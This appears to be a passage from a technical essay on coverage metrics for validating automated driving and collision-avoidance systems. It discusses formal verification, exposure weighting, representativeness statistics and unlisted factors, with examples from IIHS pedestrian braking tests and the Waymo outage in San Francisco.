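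As developers add attributes, each one needs more bins, so the number of cells rises even faster than k^d. If one attribute needs ten bins by itself, three attributes with similar effects need 30 bins each, because three worst-case changes at once must now fit within the same margin. That makes 27,000 cells instead of 1,000. Ten such attributes need 100 bins each, or 100 billion billion cells instead of 10 billion.

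### Finding L

Tests alone can't establish L. The steepest change between any two tests gives only a lower limit on L, because the margin may change faster somewhere between them. In the glare example, the car might have a margin of 20 metres at both 3 and 7 degrees. The observed rate of change would be zero, and a developer who used it as L would declare everything in between safe, although the car fails from 4 to 6 degrees.

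Knowing the true L may not help much either. If the margin fell from 20 metres to −5 metres within a single degree, L would be at least 25 metres per degree, and a test at the centre of a 10-degree bin would need a margin of more than 125 metres. A single L for the whole ODD has to be large enough for the place where the margin changes fastest, so one sharp drop can make the bound useless everywhere. Developers could use a smaller L in regions where the margin changes more slowly, but they would have to justify it separately for each region.

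Some systems have no finite L. A planner that switches from following a lorry to overtaking it may produce very different margins at two nearly equal speeds. The bound fails wherever such a jump can occur, even if the car is safe on both sides of it.

Developers can calculate an L for a neural network from its weights. Each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a certain factor, so the product of these factors is a valid bound for the whole network, but it is often too large to use. If each of 20 layers can at most double a difference, the bound allows a factor of about a million, though no realistic pair of inputs may come close. The bound also relates changes in the network's inputs to changes in its output, whereas the developer needs to relate degrees of sun elevation to metres of stopping distance.

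Physics can provide a better bound for some attributes, such as speed when the braking force is known. Developers can also predict what happens between tests by fitting a statistical model to the test results. Weissensteiner and Stettinger describe a method by Tu and colleagues that estimates the probability of failure across the whole parameter space. It works well for parts of a driving system, especially the planner, but its bins become inefficient in higher dimensions unless developers take further measures. Li and colleagues instead use a simplified substitute for the driving system to choose a small number of tests, which Weissensteiner and Stettinger consider limiting for more complex ODDs. Both methods give estimates that depend on the fitted or substitute model being right where nobody has tested.

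### Hungar's guarantee

Hungar (2020), in *A Concept of Scenario Space Exploration with Criticality Coverage Guarantees*, aims to guarantee that a selection of simulated tests is enough to assert a driving system's safety. For nearly all interesting systems, simulation can run only a tiny fraction of the possible test cases, so the guarantee must also cover the cases that aren't run. It rests on assumptions about the system's inner workings and about how to express the safety of a traffic situation mathematically. Hungar uses these assumptions to derive a coverage criterion for when the simulation can stop. Under some additional conditions, meeting the criterion implies enough coverage to assert that the system is safe.

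The Lipschitz bound shows why a guarantee of this kind needs both a mathematical measure of safety and an assumption about how the system works. A pass at 5 degrees of sun elevation doesn't by itself show how close the car came to failing. Even if the measured margin is large, the car could still crash at 4.5 degrees if nothing is assumed about how the system works.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the simulation is valid. If a simulator rendered glare too weakly, the tests could meet the criterion and still miss the fault. Weissensteiner and Stettinger object that assumptions about a vehicle's behaviour are difficult to sustain for a complete, production-ready driving system. They were discussing a method for estimating coverage of critical scenarios, but the objection also applies to guarantees like this one. In *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage*, Hungar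 later outlined a procedure for reaching the required coverage, and was still implementing and testing it at the time.

### Proving a cell safe

Formal verification does not need a known L because it analyses the network's calculations over a whole cell at once. A simple method replaces each input with its range and carries the ranges through the network. For example, if x lies between 4 and 5 and y between 1 and 2, then 2x − 3y + 1 lies between 3 and 8. If the network advises a climb whenever this value is positive, it advises a climb everywhere in the cell.

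The calculated ranges can be wider than the true ones. For example, x − x is always zero, but a tool that treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated will calculate a range from −1 to 1 when x lies between 0 and 1. The tool may then fail to prove something true, and the developer has to split the cell or use a more precise method. But the calculated range always includes the true one, so a successful proof holds at every point in the cell.

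Knowing the advice in each cell isn't enough for collision avoidance, because an encounter lasts many seconds and passes through many cells. Reachability analysis follows all the possible paths:

1. Mark every cell in which an encounter can begin.
2. For each marked cell, find all the advisories that the network could give anywhere in it.
3. Calculate everywhere the aircraft could be one second later under each of those advisories, given limits on their acceleration.
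4. Mark every cell that overlaps this region.
5. Repeat from step 2 until closest approach, and check whether any marked cell contains a near mid-air collision.

For example, in one cell of the VerticalCAS grid of Stefani and colleagues, the intruder is 600 to 630 ft above the ownship, which is climbing at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/min. If the intruder flies level and the ownship's rate doesn't change, the gap shrinks by 17 to 20 ft in one second, to between 580 and 613 ft. This range overlaps two altitude bins, so the analysis marks everything from 570 to 630 ft as reachable. The extra width accumulates with each step, and with wide bins a safe system may appear to reach a collision.

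Julian and Kochenderfer used reachability analysis of this kind for their VerticalCAS proof. The proof covers every path that its assumptions allow, whereas a simulated encounter follows only one. It depends on the assumed limits on acceleration, because a pilot who responded more weakly than assumed could enter cells that the analysis never marked.

If a developer proves cells safe one at a time, the percentage proved describes how the system behaves, whereas ordinary coverage describes which cells the developer has tested. If the developer has proved 90% of the cells safe, the remaining 10% may or may not contain failures.

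This method works best for networks with a few physical inputs, such as the five in VerticalCAS. A camera network is much harder to analyse because its inputs are pixel values, perhaps two million of them, rather than sun elevation. The images from a sunrise between 0 and 10 degrees form a curve in a two-million-dimensional space, and a box large enough to contain that curve also contains countless images that no camera would record. The network will almost certainly give wrong outputs for some of them, so the proof will fail even if the car handles every real sunrise safely. To analyse only the real images, the developer would need an exact mathematical model of how sunlight, wet roads and lens flare change each pixel, and the proof would then depend on that model being right.

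## Counting cells equally or by how often they occur

A developer who claims to have covered 90% of an ODD may mean 90% of its cells, or the cells in which 90% of operation takes place. The second figure is exposure-weighted coverage:

exposure-weighted coverage = sum of the exposures of all covered cells

Suppose a shuttle's ODD combines five kinds of weather with four speed bands, giving 20 cells. The shuttle spends 70% of its time in one cell and 20% in another, both in dry weather. It spends the remaining 10% equally across the other 18 cells.

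| Test set | Cells covered | Exposure-weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A: one test in each of the two common cells | 10% | 90% |
| B: one test in each of the 18 rare cells | 90% | 10% |
| C: 100 tests at random moments of operation | 48% on average | 94% on average |

Sets A and B could each support a claim of "90% covered", although they have no cell in common. Set C resembles ordinary road testing, which soon covers the cells that make up most of the operating time but leaves many rare cells empty.

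If exposure-weighted coverage is 94%, the shuttle will spend 6% of its time in untested cells. A developer can estimate this share without knowing the exposures if the tests are independent random draws from operation. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of cells with exactly one test divided by the total number of tests. Set C has 5.8 such cells on average, so the estimate averages 5.8%, compared with a true average of 5.7%.

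### Crediting a test with the probability of its region

Weissensteiner and Stettinger base their safety criteria on exposure-weighted coverage, using a method from Weissensteiner's earlier work. Each test value represents a region of an attribute's range, and its credit is the probability that the attribute falls in that region. If f is the probability density of speed in operation, a test that represents speeds from a to b earns

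credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from a to b

A test at 50 km/h that represents speeds from 45 to 55 km/h counts as 20% coverage if the car spends a fifth of its time at those speeds. For independent attributes, the percentage for a combination is the product of the individual percentages.

The method doesn't use fixed bins. It finds the regions with k-means clustering, a standard algorithm for grouping data:

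1. Draw many values from the attribute's distribution and choose a number of centres.
2. Assign each value to its nearest centre, move each centre to the mean of its values, and repeat until the centres settle.
3. Adapt the regions until their variances are within a set limit.
4. Use a representative value from each region, usually its mean, as the test value.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a low variance means that most values in a region are close to the tested one. The attribute's total variance is fixed and equals the average variance within regions plus the variance between their centres. K-means therefore also spreads the test values apart when it reduces the variance within regions. It puts more centres where values are common, so the regions there are narrower.

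This method makes coverage depend on whether the car passes its tests, unlike the hit rule that Stefani and colleagues use. A coverage of 95% could therefore mean that the developer didn't test the other 5% or that the car failed there.

### 100% coverage from a single test

The regions together fill the whole range, so their probabilities add up to 100%. If the car passes every test, coverage is therefore 100% no matter how many regions there are.

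| Tests | Width of each region | Coverage if all pass | Standard deviation within a region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 km/h | 100% | 34.6 km/h |
| 3 | 40 km/h | 100% | 11.5 km/h |
| 12 | 10 km/h | 100% | 2.9 km/h |

Weissensteiner and Stettinger describe one provider that claims total coverage after coarse testing and another that claims nearly total coverage after much finer testing. The first has the higher percentage but weaker evidence, so they add a second criterion that limits the variance within regions. The standard deviations in the table would show this variance. To make it easier to interpret, they compare it with the variance of evenly spaced tests on a uniform distribution. A developer can then say that a set of tests is as fine as, for example, twelve equal regions.

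When each region's variance is weighted by its probability, a rare region can be very wide without affecting the total much. Suppose the car spends 99% of its time below 60 km/h, spread evenly over twelve regions of 5 km/h, and the other 1% spread evenly over a single region from 60 to 120 km/h. The weighted variance is about 5 (km/h)², the same as for equal regions less than 8 km/h wide, but a single test at 90 km/h represents everything from 60 to 120 km/h. The sampling method also limits each region's variance separately, but the limit is higher for rarer regions.

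Weissensteiner and Stettinger also suggest a rule that combines the two criteria:

required coverage = 1 − 1/(250r + 10)

Here r is the "residual risk", derived from the variance. At r = 0.02, the car needs 93.3% coverage. As r rises, the requirement approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a developer with 100% coverage satisfies the rule at any variance, even after a single test per attribute. The formula is a simplified illustration, but it shows that the variance needs its own upper limit. The name "residual risk" is also misleading, because r measures how coarse the testing was, not how likely the car is to crash. Weissensteiner and Stettinger acknowledge that variance is a weak measure of risk.

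One proposal is to set coverage thresholds at levels familiar from the normal distribution, such as 99.73%, the share of values within three standard deviations of the mean. A fleet that drove a million hours a year would still spend 2,700 of those hours in the uncovered 0.27%.

### Two scenarios at an intersection

Weissensteiner and Stettinger applied the method to two scenarios at an intersection, using recorded traffic from the INTERACTION dataset. In each, another road user approaches with a certain velocity, heading and lateral position, and a time offset delays its start. They compared how many tests were needed under the recorded distributions and under uniform ones, at the same weighted variance.

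| Attribute | Scenario 1, recorded | Scenario 1, uniform | Scenario 2, recorded | Scenario 2, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 6 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Time offset | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Heading | combined below | combined below | 6 | 8 |
| Lateral position | combined below | combined below | 6 | 7 |
| Heading and lateral position together | 6 | 23 | not used | not used |
| Total tests | 108 | 644 | 648 | 2,688 |

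Using the recorded distributions reduced the number of tests by 83% in the first scenario and 76% in the second. Most of the first reduction came from the strong correlation between heading and lateral position. Real vehicles used only a narrow band of combinations, and six test values represented that band as finely as 23 represented the full rectangle. These percentages do not measure how many faults the tests would find. A vehicle outside the usual band, perhaps because its driver was swerving, might be the most dangerous case.

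Otherwise the method assumes that attributes are independent, which matters for both criteria. Variances of separate attributes add up only if the attributes are uncorrelated, and probabilities multiply only if they are independent. Suppose it rains 10% of the time and the road is wet 12% of the time, including whenever it rains. If the method assumed independence, it would count a test in rain on a wet road as 1.2% instead of 10%, and a test in rain on a dry road as 8.8%, although that combination never occurs.

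In *From High-Dimensional Spaces*, Stefani and colleagues object that the method ignores complex interactions between attributes and remains vulnerable to the curse of dimensionality. Combining two correlated attributes partly answers the first objection. The second still holds, because testing every combination of ten attributes with six values each would require about 60 million tests. The method also can't yet represent limits on combinations, such as a lower maximum speed in rain.

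### Testing whether data have the right proportions

High exposure-weighted coverage doesn't make data representative. One test in each of the shuttle's 20 cells gives 100% coverage by either count, but 90% of those tests are in conditions that make up 10% of operation. This matters if the developer uses the tests to estimate how often the shuttle will fail.

*Coverage-Driven Verification*, the August 2026 study by Stefani and colleagues, proposes a way to check proportions one attribute at a time. The developer first needs a target distribution for each attribute. The preferred sources are, in order, real-world data, a reference simulation, a physically motivated assumption, and expert knowledge or standards. The researchers demonstrated the method on the vertical collision avoidance data and similar data from a companion system that gives horizontal advisories, basing their targets on expert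 knowledge and engineering assumptions.

The table shows six of the eight attributes, with the study's rating after each value. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and Cramér's V both measure how far the data are from the target, and zero means a perfect match.

| Attribute | Target | Bin coverage | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) |
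| Ownship's vertical rate | normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach (vertical) | uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| Range to intruder | uniform | 100% | 0.0236 (excellent) | 0.0212 (excellent) |
| Bearing of intruder | uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 (fail) | 0.2782 (moderate) |
| Relative heading | uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 (fail) | 0.5563 (fail) |

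Relative altitude filled nearly 90% of its bins, but most of the data lay within 500 ft of zero, while the target spread over a range of 5,600 ft. Bearing shows the problem even more clearly, since it filled almost every bin but still had a failing divergence.

These failures show only that the data differ from the assumed targets. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that real encounters tend to occur at small relative altitudes, so the broad normal target may be unrealistic.

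### Kullback-Leibler divergence and empty bins

If P is a bin's share of the target and Q its share of the data, then

KL divergence = sum over all bins of P × ln(P/Q)

The ratio P/Q shows how many times more common the bin is in the target than in the data. The divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, weighting each bin by how common it is in the target. It therefore rises sharply when data are missing from conditions that the target includes.

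For example, suppose the target is 90% dry weather and 10% rain.

| Data | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| 90% dry, 10% rain | 0 | 0 |
| 99% dry, 1% rain | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 100% dry, no rain | 1.06, with a floor of one in a million | 0.33 |

Q is zero for rain in the last row, which would make the divergence infinite. Stefani and colleagues avoid this by giving each empty bin a floor value of one in a million and rescaling the shares to add up to 1. The result then depends on the floor. At one in a thousand, the divergence in the last row would be 0.37, which is "poor" instead of "fail" on the study's scale, and at one in a billion it would be 1.75. They keep the same floor for every attribute so that others can reproduce the results, but the choice of floor is still arbitrary.

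In a dataset of 1.97 million rows, one row is about half a millionth of the data, so the floor makes an empty bin count as if it contained two rows. Adding a single real row to an empty altitude bin could therefore make the divergence slightly worse.

In the second row of the table, rain is ten times rarer in the data than in the target, yet the study's scale rates the divergence of 0.14 as "good". The researchers describe their thresholds as engineering guidance, since EASA doesn't prescribe any.

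### Why the chi-squared test rejected everything

EASA's guidance mentions the chi-squared test as one way to check proportions. If O is the number of data points observed in a bin and E the number expected under the target, the test statistic is

χ² = sum over all bins of (O − E)²/E

The test rejects the target if χ² is larger than chance would plausibly produce. But for a fixed difference in proportions, χ² grows with the amount of data. Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time and the target is 50%. With 100 tosses, χ² is 0.04, far below the 5% threshold of 3.84. With a million tosses, it is 400 and the test rejects the target, even though the coin is just as close to fair as before.

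Stefani and colleagues applied the test to time to closest approach, which was almost uniform by design. The test rejected the uniform target at every number of bins they tried, and more bins made the result worse. With so many rows, the test detects differences too small to matter. It also assumes that the rows are independent, which they aren't.

Cramér's V removes most of this effect by dividing by n, the number of data points:

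V = √(χ²/n)

For the coin, V is 0.02 with either number of tosses. It stays finite when a bin is empty, so it needs no floor. But in small datasets, V does depend on sample size. With 1,000 data points and 100 equally likely bins, chance alone gives a V of about 0.31, so the study's scale would rate perfectly representative data as "poor".

The published values of V look too small. By the formula above, a V of 0.168 means that the altitude data and their target differ by at most 8.4 percentage points over any group of bins. Such a small difference is hard to reconcile with how concentrated the altitude data are, and it would keep the divergence below about 0.4, but the divergence is 1.04. For time to closest approach, a V of 0.0013 with at most 1.97 million rows similarly implies a χ² of no more than 3.3, well below the value of about 123 needed to reject a target with 100 bins.

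The calculation may also have divided χ² by the number of bins minus one. Correcting this would multiply most of the values by about ten. Altitude's V would then be about 1.7, and the same four attributes would fail on both measures. The measures would no longer disagree, so there would be no need for the paper's explanation that empty bins inflate the divergence.

An earlier project had the opposite problem of too little data. In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and Collins Aerospace studied a neural network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft bearings for maintenance on the ground. The project was mainly about formal methods but also used statistics to check data quality. According to Stefani and colleagues, it compared the durations of flight regimes with normal distributions, mainly using the chi-squared test. The test could reject data that visually matched the target, its result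 could change with the significance level, and small or empty bins made it less reliable.

### Complete and representative at once

Stefani and colleagues require every bin to contain data before they accept either measure. Altitude, with 89.65% coverage, therefore fails their criterion regardless of its divergence. They check combinations only after an attribute has passed, because adding data to correct the proportions also changes which combinations occur.

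But adding data to fill rare combinations also changes the proportions. For the shuttle, 20 tests are enough to cover every cell. If each cell's share of the tests must also match how often it occurs, the smallest set has 180 tests, with 126 in the most common cell, 36 in the next and one in each of the others. If one cell had an exposure of one in a million, a complete and exactly proportional set would need a million tests.

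A developer can avoid this by testing rare conditions more often and then correcting for it. Suppose half the tests are in rain, which makes up 10% of operation, and the shuttle fails 2% of tests in rain and 0.1% in dry weather. The raw failure rate is 1.05%, but weighting the two rates by exposure gives 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%. The weighted rate is a fair estimate even though the tests overrepresent rain, as long as the tests within each cell are representative.

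Correct proportions for each attribute don't guarantee correct combinations either. Suppose that half of operation is in rain and that, independently, half is at night. Data made up of half rainy days and half dry nights match both targets but contain no rainy nights. Joint coverage of the vertical system's data was only about 3%, and joint proportions are outside the August study's scope.

### When the operating distribution is uncertain

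Both exposure-weighted coverage and representativeness require a distribution that the developer usually has to estimate. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, at the University of Warwick, report representativeness as an interval to reflect this. They start with prior beliefs about how often each combination of conditions occurs, then update them with observations. If y is the expected share of a condition and the developer has observed it k times in n drives, the updated estimate is

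(s × y + k)/(s + n)

where s is the strength of the prior belief, expressed as a number of imaginary drives. The method allows a range of values for s, and for y as well, so it produces a range of estimates.

For example, suppose a developer expects rain on 10% of drives and observes it on 10 of 40. If the expectation has a strength between 5 and 20, the estimated share of drives with rain is between 20% and 23%. If 30% of the test scenarios include rain, that is 7 to 10 percentage points more than the estimate for operation. With rain on 1,000 of 4,000 drives, the same strengths give estimates between 24.9% and 25.0%.

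The researchers measure the overall difference with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. A distance of 0.05 means that the two shares of any group of conditions differ by at most 5 percentage points.

In their example, five attributes with two values each give 32 combinations. They generated 1,600 scenarios and deliberately included more of the difficult conditions, for instance by giving adverse weather 1.4 times its usual weight and urban roads 1.3 times. The distance was between 0.00114 and 0.00452, which they interpret as strong representativeness.

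The reported distance is surprisingly small. By the paper's own probabilities, the extra weights shift about 11% of the total from some combinations to others, which is a distance of 0.11. The reported distance also roughly doubles when the prior's strength doubles, which happens only if the operational observations have the same proportions as the scenarios. The example therefore seems to have compared the scenarios largely with themselves. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues warn of a related danger, that scenarios and operational estimates often come from the same limited data and share its biases.

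The interval in the example also reflects only uncertainty about the strength of the prior, not chance variation in the sample. With 10 rainy drives out of 40, the true share could plausibly be from about 13% to 41%, a much wider range than 20% to 23%. The method also assumes that observations are independent. Real ODDs have many more combinations to estimate than the example does.

### Whether improbable cells deserve a test

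Stefani and colleagues pursue strict completeness in *From High-Dimensional Spaces*, but acknowledge that it can direct testing towards improbable cells. Cotroneo and co-workers' RELAI scheme instead samples inputs according to an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. The shuttle's developer reaches 90% of operation with one test in each of the two common cells, and each further cell adds only about half a percentage point. Eighteen more tests in those two cells might prevent more failures than eighteen tests in other cells, because one test shows little about the rest of its cell.

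Strict completeness has the advantage of not depending on a forecast. If every cell is covered, exposure-weighted coverage is 100% for any distribution of operation within the grid. If the shuttle moves to a rainier town and the share of the 18 rare cells rises from 10% to 40%, set A's exposure-weighted coverage falls from 90% to 60%, even though the tests haven't changed. Weissensteiner and Stettinger themselves expect such shifts, because traffic will change as automated vehicles become more common. Developers who use exposure can update the distribution from fleet data, but only after conditions have begun to change.

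Estimates are also least reliable for rare conditions. If a condition never occurs in 10,000 independently sampled hours, its true exposure could still be as high as about one hour in 3,300, at 95% confidence. A fleet driving a million hours a year might then spend about 300 of them in a condition that the developer had assigned zero probability.

Low exposure doesn't imply low risk. Suppose a common cell has an exposure of 10% and the car crashes there once in a million encounters, while a rare cell has an exposure of 0.001% and the car crashes there half the time. The rare cell causes 50 times as many crashes but counts for a ten-thousandth as much in exposure-weighted coverage. Developers could give more weight to cells where a crash would be severe, but they can't weight cells by the probability of a crash because they don't know it before testing.

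Weissensteiner and Stettinger reply that searching for critical cases belongs mainly in development, because which cases are critical depends on the particular car. They want a validation method that works for any car and supports a claim about the whole ODD. This is reasonable if developers do both the search and the validation, but exposure-weighted coverage doesn't show whether they have done the search.

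As a compromise, Stefani and colleagues let developers use likelihood to decide which empty cells to test first, which leaves the requirement unchanged, or to exclude cells if the certification authority agrees. The authority would need to limit the total exposure of the excluded cells as well as the exposure of each one, because 100,000 cells with an exposure of one in a million each would together make up 10% of operation. It would also need to consider how severe a failure in any of them could be.

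## Factors missing from the list

Equal counting and exposure weighting both start from the same list of attributes. A condition that nobody listed has no bins and no cells, so it can't lower either percentage, however common or dangerous it is. If it affects the system's behaviour, it is an unlisted factor. Such factors limit what any coverage figure can show, for these reasons:

1. A coverage figure depends only on the values that the listed attributes take in the tests.
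2. An unlisted factor can decide whether the system fails.
3. A set of tests can therefore reach 100% while that factor never varies, even if the system always fails at the factor's other values.

### A full grid and a hidden factor

Suppose an automatic braking system has an ODD with two attributes, rain in three classes and speed in four bands, which makes 12 cells. The ODD does not include pedestrians' clothing as an attribute, but the car always brakes for a pedestrian in plain clothes and never for one in reflective clothes.

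| Test set | Clothing of the test dummy | Tests passed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one test in each cell | always plain | 12 of 12 | 100% |
| B: one test in each cell | always reflective | 0 of 12 | 100% |

Both sets contain the same combinations of rain and speed, so any formula that uses only rain and speed must give them the same coverage. A rule that credits only passed tests, like Weissensteiner and Stettinger's, would give set B zero but still give set A 100%, and a developer who owns only a plain dummy will run set A.

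Testing the same grid more thoroughly doesn't cover a missing factor. With fifty tests in each cell, or speed bins a tenth as wide, every test would still use the plain dummy. A Lipschitz bound could extend each result to nearby speeds and rain intensities, but not to other clothes.

A listed attribute that never varies is easier to notice than a factor missing from the list. Stefani and colleagues fixed the intruder's vertical rate in VerticalCAS, but anyone who restores the 32 bins for that rate can see that 31 are empty.

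A list can miss a factor even when every object in the scene is ordinary. Philip Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares a pedestrian resting a hand on an ordinary stop sign with a construction worker holding a portable one. The car should stop at the ordinary sign and continue when the way is clear, but at the portable sign it should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, so a grid that lists only objects puts them in the same cell.

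### Pedestrians in reflective and yellow clothing

The clothing example resembles a real experiment. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three 2023 cars for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night. With low beams, the researchers ran up to three trials in each of 24 conditions, which combined four outfits, three levels of street lighting and two crossing directions. They also tested two conditions with high beams.

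The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. The Honda and the Mazda never slowed for a dummy in black clothes with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, although both slowed in some conditions when it wore plain black clothes. The table shows how much the Mazda slowed on average with low beams.

| Clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
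|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The jacket helped on an unlit road but hurt at 20 lux, the level US guidance recommends for crosswalks. A developer who tested it at only one lighting level could have concluded that it helps or that it hurts, depending on the level.

The institute's standard rating test would not have revealed any of this, because its dummies always wear black shirts and blue trousers (Carrier Management, 2025). Clothing was therefore an unlisted factor in that test, which had given the CR-V an "advanced" rating for avoiding pedestrians at night. The manufacturers may have tested other clothes. The study is small, and its reflective strips were on black fabric, whereas road workers usually wear them on fluorescent material, which the cars might recognise better.

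Koopman describes a similar failure in an early perception system, which had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. His team concluded that the developers had apparently not trained it in rain or in construction zones, where such clothing is common. He doesn't name the system or give a failure rate. Rain is on the standard attribute lists, so an ordinary coverage check would have shown that it was missing from the training data. Clothing colour was probably unlisted, so the same check would not have covered it. Recordings from real rainy days would probably have included some yellow raincoats, but artificial rain added to dry recordings would not.

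### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that its choice is safe. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and some cars waited a long time for an answer.

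The Voice of San Francisco reported 1,593 stoppages. Just over 800 of the taxis entered the affected area that day, so some stopped more than once. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in total. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counted at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car, and one in which the taxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Its summary gives the number of stalled taxis as more than 1,500, but that figure seems to be a count of stoppages rather than vehicles.

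Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. How long a car stayed stuck depended largely on how many other cars were requesting help at the same time, which isn't a condition of the road around that car. Waymo declined to tell a city hearing how many cars it has per remote operator, but invented numbers can show the effect. Suppose 70 assistants are on duty, each request takes half a minute to handle, and each car requests help after every three minutes of driving.

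| Cars in the outage | Average stop per request | Cars stationary at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 minutes | about 14 |
| 800 | 2.7 minutes | about 380 |

Every car follows the same rules in both rows. A developer could test a single car at dark traffic lights in every combination of weather, speed and road type, reach 100% coverage and never see the queue.

Waymo has not said whether it had tested for an outage on this scale, only that its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller ones. The number of simultaneous requests was therefore either unlisted or listed but not tested at a high enough value. Such a surge was foreseeable. A year earlier, in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) had discussed mass strandings of robotaxis and asked what would happen if a disaster cut power to traffic signals. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar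 Bryant Walker Smith called the conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable" and recalled that he and Matt Wansley had urged planning for overwhelmed remote assistants. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it was an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. If he is right, even a complete list of road conditions would not have included the cause.

### Do unlisted factors vary anyway?

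Covering the listed factors can also vary unlisted factors that are correlated with them. Suppose 60% of people at roadworks wear reflective clothing, compared with 2% elsewhere. Ten randomly chosen encounters at real roadworks would almost certainly include someone in reflective clothing, but the chance would be only 18% for ten encounters elsewhere. Listing roadworks as an attribute would help, but only if the tests use real roadworks. On a test track, a developer could cover the roadworks bin by placing a few cones around the usual dummy, without changing its clothing.

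Field data are better in this respect because everything varies on a real road, including factors that nobody has thought of. If a factor is present in one encounter in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 independent encounters has a 63% chance of including it, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. A simulator that gives all pedestrians the same clothes will never include one dressed differently, no matter how many times it is run.

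However, field data reflect the place and season in which developers collected them. Koopman gives the examples of heavy parkas in summer and shorts in winter, ordinary clothes that a dataset from the wrong season would lack. Even if the data include an unlisted factor, it may occur too rarely for a network to learn from it, and the coverage figure won't show how often it occurs.

Developers also lose factors when they convert recordings into scenarios for simulation, because a scenario contains only what its format describes. In their 2025 review, de Gelder and colleagues give the example of the colour of the vehicle ahead, which the scenario must specify only if the system responds differently to different colours. A scenario that omits colour could therefore be adequate for a car that relies on radar but not for one that relies on a camera. If the system uses a neural network, the developer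 may not know that colour matters until the car fails.

### Adding the factor to the grid

Once someone has identified a factor, the developer can simply list it. But this makes the coverage figure drop sharply. Suppose the existing tests cover c of M cells, the new factor has k bins, and every test so far used the same value of it. The grid grows to kM cells, and the tests still cover c of them:

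new coverage = c / (kM) ≤ 1/k

In the braking example, adding four kinds of clothing increases the grid from 12 cells to 48, and coverage falls from 100% to 25%. If the developer also distinguishes adults from children, there are 96 cells and coverage is 12.5%. A competitor who ran the same tests but kept the original list could still report 100%. A target for joint coverage therefore rewards developers for keeping their lists short.

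Regulators could reduce this incentive by prescribing a minimum list of factors, or by asking developers to state every factor they held constant. Comparing the number of covered cells would also help a little, because that number stays at 12 when developers add a factor.

Adding clothing lowers coverage less when coverage is measured by pairs of bins instead of cells. The grid of rain, speed and clothing has 40 such pairs, and the original 12 tests cover 19 of them, or 47.5%. Covering all the pairs takes as few as 16 tests, compared with 48 for all the cells. This reduction matters because there may be many factors to add.

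No method of counting helps with factors nobody has identified, and there is no limit to how many there could be. Developers need another way to discover that their list is incomplete.

### How much recorded driving do the categories explain?

One way to find gaps is to start from recorded driving and check how much of it the list can describe. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, did this for a list of ten scenario categories, such as another car cutting in or the car ahead slowing down. They calculated

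time coverage = moments that belong to at least one scenario / all recorded moments

They used HighD, a dataset of more than 40,000 km of driving that drones filmed at six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the "ego vehicle", meaning the one under study, and found more than 200,000 scenarios. Time coverage was about 75%. In the remaining quarter of the time, there was no other vehicle, or no other vehicle was doing anything that the ten categories describe. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" raised time coverage to 100%.

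Unlike an ordinary grid, this measure can reveal that a whole type of situation is missing. Nobody has to guess the missing type in advance, because the unexplained moments indicate it.

But it can't reveal a missing factor in a moment that already has a category. When a car follows a lorry with a loose load, the moment counts as covered because it fits the category of following a leading vehicle. Broad categories make this worse. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would give 100% coverage immediately but could still miss important details. Their software can also raise the figure by detecting scenarios that didn't happen.

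Even 100% time coverage can leave out nearby vehicles. The same study also measured the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in some scenario. This share was 100% for vehicles within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, but fell substantially with vehicles in other lanes included. A vehicle two lanes away doesn't play a main part in any of the ten categories. Adding "no leading vehicle" wouldn't change this, because that category doesn't describe any other vehicle.

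Neither measure can detect a factor that is missing from the recording itself. HighD consists of the paths of cars and trucks, so a dirty camera lens or a driver's hand signal would not affect the result.

### Estimating the unseen

The Good–Turing estimate, which gave the share of the shuttle's operation in untested cells, also works for types that nobody listed in advance. It then estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a type not seen before, which *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the missing mass. As with cells, the estimate is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of observations. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea from Alan Turing.

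For example, suppose a fleet records 2,000 events in which a car needed help, and engineers label each one by its cause. If 40 causes occur only once, an estimated 40/2,000, or 2%, of future events will have a cause that isn't yet in the records.

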